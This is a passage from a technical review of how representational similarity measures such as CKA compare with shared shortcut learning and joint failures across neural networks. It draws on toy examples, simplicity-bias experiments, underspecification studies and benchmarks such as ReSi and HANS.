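Their main evidence for CKA is a matching test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting points, and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. With CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. The figure was 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that mostly ignores $A$. On transformers, all the methods passed. So CKA can recognise corresponding layers, but the difference between an early layer and a late one is much coarser than the difference between two shortcuts.

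Kornblith and colleagues also found that the directions two copies shared were mostly the ones with the highest variance. In the layer before the output, the copies shared about ten directions, which is the number of classes in the dataset. Two accurate classifiers may therefore get a high CKA in their last layers simply because both separate the classes, just as they may have high raw agreement simply because both are usually right.

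### Two misleading pairs of networks

Suppose two networks each have a layer with 51 uncorrelated directions, all with unit variance, and that the number of test inputs is unlimited. One direction is common to both networks, and both answer "yes" when it is positive. The other 50 are private, meaning that they are uncorrelated with anything in the other network. The numerator of CKA is 1, and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{51}$, so

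$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{51}\,\sqrt{51}} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 0.02$$

Yet the two networks give the same answer to every input, so the second is useless as a backup.

Now suppose the networks share 50 directions, and each also has one private direction, which it uses to answer. CKA is $50/51$, or about 0.98, but the answers are unrelated if the private directions are independent.

The score goes wrong because it weights directions by their variance and takes no account of how the next layer uses them. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions into which a representation's variance divides:

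$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^X_i\,\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component $i$, and $u_i$ is the pattern of that component's values across the inputs. The formula does not include the weights that turn the representation into an answer.

In the first pair, stretching the shared direction in both networks and shrinking the weights applied to it by the same factor would change the CKA score without changing either network's answers. The last column of this table gives the corresponding value for Procrustes similarity, a related measure.

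| Variance of the shared direction | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

The same weighting makes CKA insensitive to low-variance directions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed an intuitive test of sensitivity to principal components. For example, if a layer has one direction of variance 100 and 50 directions of variance 1, its CKA with the original stays above 0.99 after all 50 are deleted, even if the network's answers depended on those directions.

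This matters for shortcuts because a feature may have high variance for reasons other than its importance to the answer, such as being easy to compute. Suppose two networks each rely equally on a simple feature with variance 10 and a complex one with variance 1. If they share only the simple feature, CKA is 0.99, and if they share only the complex one, it is 0.01. A simple, common shortcut may therefore dominate the score.

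### Other ways to compare representations

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two sets of distances. CKA also starts from comparisons between inputs but processes them differently. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a comparison of many models with brain data in which RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of only 0.64.

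*Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains after rotating one representation, and usually rescaling it, to fit the other as closely as possible. Procrustes adds up the strengths of the shared directions, while CKA adds up their squares, so the largest directions dominate Procrustes less than they dominate CKA in the table above. Klabunde and colleagues describe a study of BERT and ResNet image classifiers in which Procrustes generally tracked changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did.

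*Nearest-neighbour overlap* finds the few inputs closest to each input in each network, then averages the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share. A single extreme input has little effect on it. But the distances still depend on variance, so in the first pair of networks the 50 unused directions would affect them far more than the one that is used.

None of these scores accounts for how the rest of the network uses the representation. *Model stitching* does, by connecting the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer and testing whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with one form of stitching and found that the two can differ significantly when the test inputs are chosen so that the first network represents them similarly. It also states that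 CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning.

### One function, many representations

Pairs like the first toy pair are easy to find in simple networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for a network with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1 x$ is the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation but not the outputs. The representation can vary even more if the layer has room for information that the task doesn't need. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the inputs, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

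The study measured similarity with RSA and linear prediction instead of CKA, but its proofs concern the matrix of dot products between inputs' representations. CKA compares the same matrices, so the result carries over. Two networks can compute the same function with very different matrices. They can also have the same matrix but compute different functions, because later layers can turn the same representation into different answers.

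They then looked for conditions that would remove this freedom. Good performance on new data does not remove it, since a network can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset with an almost arbitrary hidden representation. Robustness to input noise doesn't remove it either, because the noise affects the output only through the product $W_2W_1$, which many pairs of matrices share.

Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the representation. An error in $W_2$ gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in $W_1$ gets multiplied by $W_2$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to

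$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

plus a constant, where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs. Minimising this sum removes any activity that the output doesn't need. It also fixes the matrix of dot products completely, so that only a rotation or reflection of the representation remains free, and CKA ignores those.

This pressure would make CKA reflect function in the toy networks. In the first pair, it would delete the 50 private directions, which add to the activations but contribute nothing to the answer. Only the shared direction would remain, and CKA would rise from 0.02 to 1. In the second pair, it would delete the 50 shared directions, and CKA would fall from 0.98 to 0. CKA's reliability as a guide to function therefore depends partly on how much unused activity real networks carry.

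Braun and colleagues checked the main points on a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also made edits that preserve the network's outputs exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons that later layers don't use. The edits did not hurt test accuracy, but several made accuracy fall faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

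Their analysis covers all existing solutions but does not determine which ones training finds. They suggest that ordinary training may favour the economical ones, but call this an inductive bias (a built-in tendency of the method), not a general principle.

### What a high score guarantees

Yamins and Nayebi give a starker example of a low score. Two networks compute the same function from the same two features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, while network B has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Each network divides the relevant output weight among the copies, so the outputs are identical. A linear map can also convert either representation into the other without error. But

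$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies, 0.02 for a hundred, and tends to zero. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that two networks contain different information, let alone that they will fail on different inputs.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that as linear CKA approaches 1, the best rotation and rescaling brings one representation close to the other, and a linear map from one predicts the other well. The share of variance that the linear map fails to predict is at most proportional to $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ in well-behaved cases, and to $\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{CKA}}$ in general. The proof does not extend to nonlinear kernels, because a score of 1 with such a kernel need not imply any linear relation.

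The guarantee is about total variance, though, and the second toy pair satisfies it. In that pair, a linear map from one network predicts 50/51 of the other's variance, but the remaining 2% all lies in the direction that determines the answer. Even a CKA of exactly 1 applies only to the inputs tested, and the two networks' later layers may still use different directions of the same representation.

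Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic about networks without redundant parts. They prove that if two such networks have linearly related outputs, then, apart from exceptional settings of the weights, their earlier layers also match, neuron by neuron up to scale. Their CKA score would then be 1 if duplicate features and differences of scale were removed first. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters less for hard tasks, which leave a network little room for redundancy, but say that researchers still need to test whether real networks meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also shows only that similar outputs imply similar representations, and predicting shared failures from a similarity score requires the converse.

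### A few inputs can set the score

CKA also depends heavily on inputs with unusually large activations. Suppose two networks each have 50 private directions of unit variance, so their CKA is about zero on a test set of 10,000 inputs. Now suppose that on ten of those inputs, both networks also produce an activation of 100, about fourteen times the typical length of an activation vector, along a direction where their activations are otherwise zero. The variance along that direction is about 10, which raises CKA to 0.67. A simple check is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations. Switching to a Gaussian kernel also reduces their effect.

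Extreme activations in only one network have the opposite effect and lower CKA. Two identical representations with 50 directions of unit variance have a CKA of 1. If 1% of the inputs in one of them are moved 50 units along a new direction that the next layer ignores, CKA falls to 0.27, but no answer changes. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Davari, Horoi and colleagues with showing that CKA is sensitive to such shifts, and that deliberate edits can raise or lower it without changing a network's behaviour. They cite the group's *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (2022) and later work. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment that adjusted several layers until the CKA values between them matched a pattern chosen in advance, with almost no effect on behaviour.

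Another distortion comes from the choice of test inputs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) compares two artificial systems that process objects described by two features. In one system, the similarity of two objects depends on the distance between them in this feature space, and in the other it depends on the angle. On a test set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle were correlated, so the two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. On dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle were not correlated, and the same two systems' matrices were only weakly correlated.

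Their study is about RSA, but CKA compares the same kind of matrix, so structure in the inputs can inflate it too. One remedy is to estimate how much of each matrix follows from a known property of the inputs and subtract that part. Dujmović and colleagues warn that this may not be enough when the confound is unknown. It also helps to compare models on several test sets. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

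### Small samples

With few inputs and many neurons, ordinary CKA is high even for pure noise. For two unrelated random matrices with $N$ inputs and $P$ neurons each, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues give simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

So a layer with 4,096 neurons would score about 0.04 with 100,000 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 100. The inflation is usually smaller in trained networks, whose activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

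Much of this bias comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA uses an estimate of HSIC that corrects for this bias, and its values can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on random matrices with up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose towards 1 as the number of columns increased, while the debiased version stayed near zero.

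Researchers compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brains. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each one was paired with the wrong image. Ordinary CKA dropped only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG), so most of the score had nothing to do with what people were looking at. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling. In the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for MEG. The same shuffling test works for two artificial networks and takes almost no computation.

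Debiased CKA is still not exactly unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related measure that leaves out the normalisation, the *centred kernel distance* (CKD). Its square is the average squared difference between the two networks' centred similarity values:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = E\big[(\bar{k}(u,u') - \bar{h}(u,u'))^2\big]$$

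Here $u$ and $u'$ are two random inputs, and $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{h}$ are their similarities in the first and second network. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator. If $M$ is the number of inputs, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the numbers of neurons sampled from each network, and $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$, the estimator's variance is at most proportional to

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$$

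The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so researchers can compare networks on inputs such as photographs without an impossibly large test set. The estimate is also more precise when the two representations are more alike.

However, better estimation does not change what the measure weights. In the toy examples, the squared CKD is fifty times larger for the pair with identical answers than for the pair with unrelated answers. Xiong and colleagues say that they are not arguing for CKD over other measures in general.

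Small samples are a particular problem in studies of rare subpopulations. A tester who suspects that two networks share a negation shortcut might compute CKA on only the 100 test inputs that contain a negation. Ordinary CKA could then be close to 1 for almost any two wide layers. Debiasing helps with that, but if negation shifts all 100 inputs by the same amount in the same direction, subtracting the mean in step 2 removes the suspected feature from the comparison. A better test set would pair each negated sentence with a matching sentence without the negation, so the shift would remain as a difference between the two halves.

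### An average over many tasks

There is a good argument for CKA when nobody knows in advance what the representation will be used for. Xiong and colleagues cite a result by Harvey and colleagues (2024) that CKD equals the average distance between the signals that linear decoders extract from two networks, taken over random tasks. (A linear decoder predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations.)

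A simple version of the argument starts by giving each of the $n$ inputs a random target value, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Write the targets as a vector $z$. A basic decoder weights each neuron by how strongly it varies with the target, which gives the weights $X^Tz$ and the decoded signal $XX^Tz = Kz$. The same procedure gives $Lz$ for the second network. Averaged over all random targets, the agreement between the two signals is

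$$E\big[(Kz)^T(Lz)\big] = \mathrm{tr}(KL)$$

which is the sum in step 4 of the CKA calculation. Dividing by each network's agreement with itself gives CKA. High-variance directions count for more because this decoder, unlike ordinary regression, does not correct for differences in variance.

On this reading, CKA gives sensible values for both toy pairs. The first two networks share only one direction in 51, so a random decoding task will usually give different results on them, consistent with their CKA of 0.02. The second pair would agree on nearly every such task. This average over tasks may suit someone who plans to reuse a representation for many unknown purposes, but it is less useful for choosing a backup model for one task, because it can be high or low whatever the two networks do on that task.

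## Why separately trained networks learn the same shortcut

Two networks that start from different random weights and never exchange data can still come to rely on the same shortcut feature. This is hard to study with ordinary datasets because nobody knows how many features predict the label or how well each one does. Researchers therefore build datasets in which several known features predict the label, train networks on them, and test the networks on inputs where those features predict different labels.

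### Easy features win

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, on them. To see which features a layer represented, they froze the network and trained a linear decoder to predict each feature from the layer's activations. Decoders beat chance on all three features even before the networks were trained. Colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture.

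They then trained networks on images in which two features always went together. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid orange, for example, a network can work out the label from either shape or colour. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape was much less so. In two layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to decode than texture. In both architectures, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

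A decoder can show what a layer represents, but the network may not use it, so another experiment measured use directly. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried a hard one, the XOR of two digits, which it can't. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. Five-layer networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but by a match rate of 80% they already favoured the easy one. At that rate, a network that used only the easy feature would be right 80% of the time. The best rule would follow the hard feature whenever the two conflicted and be right 90% of the time, because the features were independent apart from their link to the label.

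The order in which networks learn features suggests why this happens. When the easy feature was 65% reliable, decoders could read it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard one. The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. When the easy feature was more reliable, even nonlinear decoders had trouble finding the hard one after training, so the networks had probably never properly learned it.

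Easy features also led to more similar representations. Measured by RSA, the similarity between pairs of networks trained to classify shape averaged 0.624. Pairs trained to classify texture averaged 0.408, below the 0.619 for pairs of untrained networks. In the experiment with binary strings, pairs trained with a fully predictive easy feature had much more similar representations than pairs that had to use XOR. CKA gave a similar pattern.

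There are more ways to compute a hard feature than an easy one. Hermann and Lampinen give the example of two networks that compute XOR with two hidden neurons each. One has a neuron for "both inputs are 1" and a neuron for "at least one input is 1", so it represents 01 and 10 identically and puts 00 and 11 far apart. The other has a neuron for 01 and a neuron for 10, so it separates those two and represents 00 and 11 identically. Both networks give the same answer to every input, but the distances between inputs in one network are negatively correlated with those in the other. The networks' CKA is only 0.20 if the four inputs are equally common.

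When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both an easy feature and a hard one, the representations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone. Similarity scores are therefore better at detecting a shared easy feature than a shared hard one.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier needs if it uses only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for one class and low for the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

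Shah and colleagues prove a result about a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and small random starting weights. Its inputs have $d$ coordinates, of which only two predict the label. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. Either coordinate alone is enough to classify every example. After a few steps of gradient descent, with high probability, the weights on the first coordinate have grown to about $2/\sqrt{k}$, while those on the second are still close to their starting values and roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller.

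If −1 and 1 are equally likely, the second coordinate averages zero in both classes, so early in training only the first coordinate pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and it does so from the first step. Once the network uses the first coordinate to classify the examples correctly, few errors remain for it to learn from. This process depends little on the starting weights, which is roughly why separately trained networks nearly all end up with the same feature.

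Experiments on harder data gave the same result. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on inputs with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together had no effect. Networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

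The bias persisted when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. When the simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly and the complex features could classify all of them, networks relied on the simple one and got about 95% right. Networks that do this will largely make the same mistakes, on the examples where the simple feature indicates the wrong class.

Shah and colleagues also looked for a single small change that would make a network fail when added to every input. They found essentially the same change for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and nearly all of it was in the simple feature. Combining independently trained networks into an ensemble didn't help much, because the ensemble still didn't use any of the complex features.

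These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues call their wider claims a conjecture. They assume that misleading features in real data tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias also has limits. Hermann and Lampinen's networks used the hard feature when the easy one was weak enough.

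Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) found similar evidence in photographs. For *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, they trained five image classifiers five times each to detect skin cancer. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. For the test set, they added patches to images of malignant lesions. The classifiers got 83% to 86% right on average but only 12% to 42% on their worst group of images, and the standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point.

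The two lowest scores, 12% and 16%, came from two transformers, DeiT and ViT-B/16. If malignant lesions with a patch were the worst group for both, the two models must have failed together on at least 72% of those images. All the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the skin images from the effect of pretraining.

### Which text features win

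A 2026 forum post reports many more contests between features, this time in text. It is not peer-reviewed, and an automated research system did much of the work. Its author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

In one study, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was fine-tuned to tell apart two classes of text that differed in two features. In one of these contests, every training passage in class X was Spanish text with computer code, and every passage in class Y was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English text with code, the model classified them by language, not by the presence of code. The study covers 37 features, which form 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be combined in two ways (Spanish code against English prose, or English code against Spanish prose), which gives 1,326 contests.

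The results fit a simple ranking. Let $\Delta(A,B)$ be the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A over feature B on the test passages. The author gives each feature a strength $s$ such that

$$\Delta(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

much as chess ratings predict the result of a game between two players. For pairs left out of the calculation, these strengths predicted the winner 92.4% of the time.

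Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or "leetspeak" spelling (3 for e, 4 for a), were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. When emotional tone competed with lying, for example, the classifier labelled a flat-toned passage by its tone even though every sentence in it was false.

The order was fairly stable across models. The author repeated the fine-tuning on 100 of the pairs with four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which come from different families. The rank correlation with the original order was between 0.82 and 0.92. For linear probes, which classify passages from a model's activations without changing the model, it was 0.98 or 0.99. The post does not count joint failures, but two classifiers that follow the same wrong feature will mislabel the same passages.

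The post has a simple explanation for the probes. Suppose that feature A moves a passage's average activation by $u$ or $-u$, and feature B moves it by $v$ or $-v$. The averages of the two training classes are then $u+v$ and $-(u+v)$, and a basic probe scores a passage by its dot product with $u+v$. When the features conflict, the activation is $u-v$, and the score is

$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2$$

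The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Fine-tuned models follow this rule less closely, and the author could not find out exactly why.

### Shared data, base models and outputs

A common bias leads to a common shortcut only if the networks learn from similar material. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and varied how many training examples each pair shared. For image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, CKA rose from about 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all images shared. Most of the similarity was therefore present without any shared examples, presumably because both networks had the same architecture and learned the same classes from the same kind of photograph. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, CKA rose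 less, from 0.80 to 0.87.

Sharing a task had a larger effect. Li and colleagues made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then trained two networks on the same images while varying the labels. When one network learned shapes and the other learned digits, CKA between them was close to zero. When both learned the full combination of shape, digit and colour, it was about 0.65. The number of classes also rose, from 8 and 10 to 800, which may account for part of the increase. In a different experiment, networks shared some of their classes and the images in those classes, and more overlap slightly lowered CKA on CIFAR-100 test images.

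These experiments support the idea that overlap in data and tasks causes networks to learn similar representations, at least in small networks of the same design. More overlap may also produce more shared shortcuts, but that is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not measure errors.

The claim that a shared base model leads to shared shortcuts is also an inference. Many developers fine-tune the same pretrained network for their own tasks. If networks tend to rely on the features that are easiest to decode before training, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, two models with the same base should start out relying on the same features. But a shared base does not guarantee a shared shortcut. BERT's accuracy on one HANS category varied widely between training runs, although such runs normally start from the same pretrained weights.

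Training one model on another's outputs could pass on a shortcut more directly, because the second model is trained to treat the first model's mistakes as correct answers. If a model that always follows the word-overlap rule relabelled MNLI's training data, for example, the 261 pairs that contradict the rule would support it instead, and the second model would see no counterexamples. Li and colleagues mention such training as a way to make models similar deliberately, but they did not test it.

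### When training runs diverge

Networks that differ only in their random seed can also learn different shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still behave very differently on new kinds of input.

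One of their examples is a network with fixed random weights in its first layer and trained weights in its second. They searched for small shifts in the inputs that would harm one particular network, and found some that tripled its error but barely affected another network with different random weights. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one change defeated every network. Shah and colleagues' data had one feature that was simpler than all the rest, whereas here the random first layer gives each network its own set of features.

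D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model can use any one of a group, and each model used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank on the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank on the second (0.135).

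D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds, all of which got about 75.9% right on ImageNet. They fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger image classifier from a single pretrained checkpoint. For both models, they report that ordinary accuracy did not determine how well a copy handled new kinds of image. This is further evidence that starting from the same pretrained checkpoint does not fully determine what a model learns.

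Whether runs learn the same feature seems to depend largely on how much stronger the strongest feature is than the others. In the forum post's contests, the order was stable when one feature was much stronger than the other. When two features were nearly tied, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. About 40% of the runs in near ties learned neither feature and gave the same label to almost everything.

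Separately trained networks are also likely to learn the same shortcut when it improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected what the doctors found in their examination, which might not be visible in the image, so the most accurate model would have to use them. Any procedure that rewards accuracy on such data will push every network towards the same shortcut.

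Counterexamples in the training data weaken the pressure to learn a shortcut. Le and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs edited so that the background usually matched the type of bird. They varied the share of training images with a mismatched background and tested the network on water birds shown against land backgrounds.

| Training images with a mismatched background | Accuracy on water birds against land |
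|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 0% | 22% |

Counterexamples don't always stop a model from relying on the stronger feature. The forum post's experiment added a third group of training passages, in which the two features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. The model then classified the remaining combination by the weaker feature in 69% of feature pairs, but usually failed to do so when the gap in strength was very large.

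In a simple model that covers both outcomes, each training run learns the shortcut with probability $q$. A network that learns it fails on every misleading input, and other networks fail on none. The difficulty function then equals $q$ on those inputs, and a fraction $q^2$ of pairs fail together on all of them. That is 81% of pairs if $q$ is 0.9 and 25% if $q$ is 0.5. If one network has learned the shortcut, the probability that a second has also learned it is $q$.

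Developers can estimate $q$ by training several networks with different seeds and testing each on inputs where the shortcut misleads. A wide spread of accuracies means some seeds avoid the shortcut, so a second run may be a useful backup. If every run fails, changing the seed is unlikely to help, although a few runs can't establish this. Even if $q$ were only 0.55, five runs would all learn the shortcut about 5% of the time.

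## Tests of whether internal similarity predicts shared errors

Developers can test two networks on inputs where a shortcut misleads, but only if they already suspect that shortcut. A representational similarity score could help them detect others if pairs of networks with high scores also tended to make the same mistakes. In theory, similarity and shared mistakes can be completely unrelated, so only experiments can show how often this happens. Some researchers train networks to rely on different features and check whether a score can distinguish them. Others compare the scores of already trained models with their mistakes.

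### Networks with planted shortcuts

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using networks that classify images, text or the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. For the shortcut test, the researchers gave the training examples an artificial feature that could reveal the label. The feature always matched the label for one group of networks, was random for another, and matched in a fixed percentage of examples for the others. Each group had five networks, trained with different random seeds.

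They then ran all the networks on the same test inputs, with the artificial feature set at random. If the feature had still matched the label, a network that used it and a network that used the real content would both have separated the classes, and their representations could have looked similar for that reason alone. When the feature is random, the two networks should group the inputs differently.

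A good measure should give a higher similarity to two networks from the same group than to two from different groups. Klabunde and colleagues score a measure by using it to rank all pairs of networks from most to least similar. At each point in the ranking, *precision* is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and *recall* is the share of all same-group pairs that have appeared so far. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1.00 if every same-group pair ranks above every different-group pair. With four groups of five networks, 40 of the 190 pairs would be same-group pairs, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.2.

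The paper's worked example has one network and one dataset of each kind:

| Network and task | CKA | Procrustes | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a graph of Flickr images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18, photographs in 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CKA separated the groups perfectly for the graph network and the image network but did poorly on BERT, where twelve other measures scored higher. The three measures that compare nearest neighbours tied for the top score.

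The low scores may be due to how Klabunde and colleagues trained the BERT models. They trained the graph and image networks in the example from scratch, with the shortcut present throughout. For the BERT models, the shortcut was present only during fine-tuning, which started from pretrained copies that already differed from one another. If those earlier differences are larger than the ones the shortcut causes, two BERT models that rely on it may get no higher a similarity score than two that don't. The example covers only one language model on one task, so it doesn't show that CKA generally fails to detect shortcuts in language models.

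A perfect score also has limited practical use, because it only means that every same-group pair has a higher CKA value than every mixed pair. CKA would score 1.00 even if all same-group pairs were at 0.52 and all mixed pairs at 0.50. A developer with two networks and a single CKA value therefore can't tell whether the networks share a shortcut without reference networks of the same design that are known to use the shortcut or to avoid it.

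The test can also be too strict. Two groups of networks may both rely on the artificial feature, even though it was slightly more reliable in one group's training data. A similarity measure scores lower if it doesn't separate these groups, although their networks would fail together when the feature is misleading.

### Similar representations and similar outputs

Another of the six tests checks whether networks with similar representations also give similar outputs. On each dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For each pair, they compared the two networks' class probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. They averaged this divergence over the test inputs.

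Each measure's score is the Spearman correlation between representational similarity and output difference. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of raw values, so it depends only on the order of the pairs. In this benchmark, a positive score means that more similar representations went with more similar outputs. CKA scored 0.58 for the graph network, 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for the image network. The best measures scored 0.63, 0.56 and 0.45, respectively.

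On a task with two classes, similar outputs and shared mistakes are closely related. Film-review sentiment is either positive or negative, so two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each model is wrong on 10% of inputs, they fail together on 1% if they disagree on 18%, and on 5% if they disagree on 10%. Among equally accurate models, those that agree more must also fail together more. BERT's score of 0.48 is thus evidence that CKA has some connection with joint failure, though only indirect evidence, because the divergence compares probabilities, which can differ even when the final answers match. In the image task, which has 100 classes, the models may also disagree when both are wrong.

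CKA predicted differences in accuracy less well. The correlations were 0.27, −0.06 and 0.36, and the one near zero was for BERT. All these correlations are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent pairs, because each network belongs to many pairs.

### Predicting failure on HANS

The forerunner of this benchmark, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, includes a test with a natural shortcut. The test used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI from the same pretrained checkpoint, with different random seeds. The copies performed about equally well on MNLI's test questions, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads ranged from 0% to nearly 60%.

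The researchers chose the copy with the highest HANS accuracy as a reference. They measured the distance between its representations and those of every other copy, then correlated this distance with the gap in HANS accuracy. They compared representations on sentences from MNLI, not HANS.

| What the copies differed on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
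| Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Sentences with numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The values are Spearman correlations, averaged over the networks' layers. PWCCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis that weights directions by how much of the representation they account for.

Internal similarity measured on ordinary sentences partly predicted failures on HANS that ordinary sentences rarely expose. Two copies that each get 5% of the HANS sentence pairs right must both fail on at least 90% of them, so a score that identifies low-accuracy copies also identifies some pairs of copies that fail together.

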